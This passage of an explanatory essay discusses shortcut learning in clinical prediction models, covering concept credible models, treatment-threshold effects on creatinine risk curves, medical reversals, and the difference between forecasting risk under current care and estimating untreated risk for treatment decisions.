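One way to exclude shortcuts is to let a model use only features that experts consider relevant. Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, in *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts* (2022), argue that this discards useful information. Their example is the saber-sheath trachea, a windpipe narrowed from side to side. An earlier model had learned to use this sign to recognise flare-ups of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease on X-rays. Most clinicians asked to list the relevant features would name overinflated lungs but not the windpipe, although radiologists had described the sign years before.

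The paper divides what a model can learn into known concepts C, useful but unknown concepts U, and a shortcut S. In its simplest example, the outcome is Y = C + U, and S always equals C in the training data. Every prediction of the form

Ŷ = (1 − t)C + tS + U

then fits the training data perfectly, whatever the value of t. A method that prefers small weights picks t = 0.5, so half of the effect of C comes from the shortcut. A model restricted to C avoids the shortcut but also loses U.

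Wang and colleagues propose two solutions. The first, CCM RES, fits a model to the known concepts and then fits a second model to the remaining error. In the example, the remaining error is U, so S has nothing left to explain. This fails if S is correlated with U, because the second model can use S in place of U.

The second solution, CCM EYE, fits everything together with a penalty that favours known concepts:

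J = |θₓ| + √(|θₓ|² + |θ_c|²)

Here |θ_c| is the size of the weights on known concepts and |θₓ| is the size of all the other weights. A weight of 1 adds a penalty of 1 if it is on a known concept and 2 if it is on another feature. Splitting it equally between the two adds 0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.21, so the penalty is lowest when the whole weight is on the known concept. Other features keep a weight only if they improve the fit enough to outweigh the added penalty. The team uses the strongest penalty that does not make validation accuracy significantly worse than an ordinary model's.

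Both solutions assume that changing the shortcut does not change the known concepts, and that the shortcut adds no information about the outcome once the known concepts are available. Testing either assumption requires knowing what the shortcut is.

The team first tested the method on photographs of 200 bird species. The known concepts were visible traits such as beak colour. The shortcut was image noise, which the team had linked to the species through these traits. The table shows accuracy on test images with this link and on clean images.

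| Model | With the shortcut | Clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| Known concepts only | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Image and known concepts, no special penalty | 76.0% | 69.7% |
| CCM RES | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| CCM EYE | 76.0% | 75.2% |

The ordinary model lost 20 percentage points of accuracy when the shortcut disappeared. The model with only known concepts lost none, but because it ignored U, it was 2 to 3 points less accurate on clean images than the two new methods.

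The second test used chest X-rays to detect fluid in the lungs. The known concepts were features a network had learned for detecting an enlarged heart, which often accompanies fluid in the lungs. The team removed some of the images to create a correlation of 0.65 between being male and having fluid. CCM EYE did better than the comparison models across the test sets, but every model did much worse when the link between sex and disease was reversed. The second assumption was violated because sex provided information that the known concepts did not.

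The original EYE penalty was for linear models, so developers could apply it to a weighted sum of rules by penalising rules about recognised risk factors less than others. It would probably not correct the asthma rule. Asthma is a recognised risk factor, so its weight would get the lower penalty, and the formula does not require the weight to be positive. Wang and colleagues also assume that the shortcut has no effect on the outcome, but intensive care saves lives. Because the penalty is set by validation accuracy, a shortcut that adds enough information in the original data will stay in the model. Wang and colleagues say that experts still have to examine the unknown concepts that a model learns.

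### Why mortality can fall as creatinine rises

Muscles produce creatinine and the kidneys remove it, so a high level in the blood usually means the kidneys are failing. Doctors would expect mortality to rise with creatinine. A 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine* used glass-box models, which show the risk curve for each variable, and found that mortality peaked and then fell as creatinine rose further.

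Treatment thresholds could make recorded mortality fall as creatinine rises. Suppose that untreated mortality is 20% at a creatinine of 4 mg/dL and 30% at 6, and that doctors start dialysis at 5, which halves mortality. Recorded mortality is then 20% at 4 and 15% at 6. A rule learner could produce a rule that assigns a lower risk to creatinine above 5 than to creatinine between 3 and 5. The rule correctly describes outcomes under this hospital's care, but it is wrong about the risk of untreated kidney disease.

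A rule that contradicts clinical knowledge may point to a problem with treatment, which a developer who simply deletes the rule would miss. If patients just below the threshold for dialysis die more often than sicker patients above it, doctors may be starting dialysis too late. This pattern alone cannot prove that, because patients on either side of the threshold can differ in other ways, and dialysis has its own risks. A trial comparing earlier and later dialysis could settle the question.

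This explanation needs checking for each model. *Risk stratification for in-hospital mortality in sepsis-associated acute kidney injury patients* also reports that higher creatinine lowered the predicted risk of death. But all the patients in that study were on continuous dialysis, so the pattern cannot come from a difference between patients who were on dialysis and patients who were not. Doctors also start dialysis because of excess fluid or dangerous potassium levels, and patients who needed it despite low creatinine may have been sicker in other ways. Low creatinine can also mean that a patient has lost a lot of muscle.

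### Disagreement between clinicians, places and periods

In the children's study, answers differed by profession and years of experience. The team divided each ΔRank by the standard deviation of the ratings, so a rule with a smaller gap could rank as more disputed if the raters agreed more closely with each other. The raters and the data differed by only 9 places on a rule about children who needed a lot of oxygen, but it was the fifth most disputed rule because the standard deviation was 0.29. A rule with a gap of 22 places and a standard deviation of 1.06 came seventh. It covers children who needed little ventilator support but hardly moved their legs, a combination that raters could reasonably read either way.

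This weighting gives individual mistakes less influence and shared mistakes more. Digitale and colleagues acknowledge that experts' input does not help if the experts all have the same bias. Panel members from the same hospital are especially likely to have learned the same habits.

Clinical knowledge that is right in one place can also be wrong in another. In the data for the circulatory and respiratory warning system, about 82% of the patients in Guangzhou were on a ventilator, compared with 45% of the American patients. For continuous dialysis, the figures were 24% and 11%. An American doctor may rightly regard a patient on a ventilator as sicker than the unit's average, but in Guangzhou most patients were on one. Raters who compare a group with "the whole sample", as they did in both EAML studies, need to know what the sample is like.

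Accepted practice also changes. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) looked for medical reversals, meaning established practices that a randomised trial found to be no better than an earlier or lesser form of care. They found 396 among 1,644 trials of established practices, or 24%. The share is 13% across all 3,017 trials they reviewed, but the other 1,373 tested new practices, which cannot be reversals.

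*The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* reports 64 reversals in cancer journals from 2009 to 2018, which is 4% of all 1,542 trials and 13% of the 495 that tested established practices. Neither review shows that 13% or 24% of medical knowledge is wrong, because researchers are more likely to test practices they doubt. Most reversals also concern whether a treatment works, not how dangerous a symptom or blood value is.

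One of the reversals resembles shortcut learning. In the 1990s, observational studies linked coronary bypass surgery on a beating heart to better early results than surgery with the heart stopped. But in a randomised trial of 2,203 patients, those who had beating-heart surgery were 28% more likely to die within five years, and another trial of 4,752 patients found no significant difference. A rule derived from 1990s records that predicted a lower risk after beating-heart surgery would have matched the published evidence, because both came from patients whom surgeons had selected for the operation.

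### Forecasting under current care and choosing care

The same rule can be right for one purpose and dangerous for another. van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, distinguish four things that a patient's "risk" can mean when treatment may start after the prediction:

- the risk of the event with whatever treatment patients usually get;
- the risk of either the event or the treatment, whichever comes first;
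- the risk that the event happens before any treatment starts;
- the risk if the treatment never starts.

QRISK3 predicts a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years. Its developers used records of people who were not taking statins at the start, but some began taking them later. The predicted risk is therefore lower than the risk without statins. A doctor who reads it as the untreated risk when deciding on statins may treat too few people.

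According to van Geloven and colleagues, only the risk without treatment can inform the decision to start that treatment. Estimating that risk requires strong assumptions. The records must include the factors that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and some patients of each kind must have gone untreated. If every asthmatic patient went to intensive care, the records could not be used to estimate the risk for asthmatic patients without it. *Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) discusses a partial remedy, which is to adjust the model using the treatment's effect from outside sources such as clinical trials.

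In the invented asthma example, mortality was 7% under the first hospital's usual care and 25% without intensive care. A manager who wants to forecast deaths under that usual care needs the 7%, and a doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs something closer to the 25%. Deleting the asthma rule moves the prediction towards the average for all pneumonia patients, about 11%, which gives neither of them the figure they need.

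Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, dispute an article's claim that prediction models without a causal basis may be futile or even harmful. They call the claim overstated because a prediction model is meant to estimate the probability of an outcome, and its inputs need not cause that outcome. This is a good defence of forecasts, but it does not cover a model whose output determines who gets treatment.

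Even the untreated risk may not be enough to choose a treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart or lungs. Among patients with a high risk of death, one who has just had a transplant may benefit greatly from ECMO, while one with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a transplant may gain nothing.

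### Deleting, down-weighting or investigating

Deleting a flagged rule is quick, and it is the safest choice if the model will guide treatment and the rule would lead doctors to withhold treatment. But deletion also removes true rules, and it can remove many of them when shortcuts are rare or the judges are hasty.

Down-weighting, as in the soft version of EAML, limits the damage from a wrong decision in either direction, but it suits a doubtful rule better than one that is clearly wrong. If a penalty cuts the weight of the asthma rule from −0.5 to −0.25, the model still treats asthma as protective. Gennatas and colleagues say that the strength of the penalty should depend on the quality of both the data and the clinicians' knowledge. A single setting for the whole model cannot reflect this well, because the same clinicians may be right about coma scores and wrong about bilirubin.

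By investigating, developers can repair a fault that the other two responses only hide. Once Gennatas and colleagues knew which patients were intubated, they could tell comatose patients from ventilated ones. A developer with that information can add intubation to the model and keep the coma score, a valuable predictor. Deleting the rules with low coma scores would have discarded that predictor along with the error.

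The work is manageable if limited to the most disputed rules, but the missing variable may not exist in any database. Digitale and colleagues reviewed their disputed rules and found no major fault in the data, so they could only guess why the raters and the records disagreed. How to handle such a rule should depend on the model's intended use. If the model is for forecasting under unchanged care, developers can keep the rule and check its empirical risk regularly. If doctors will use the model to choose treatment, they should not rely on its predictions for patients the rule covers until someone has explained the rule.
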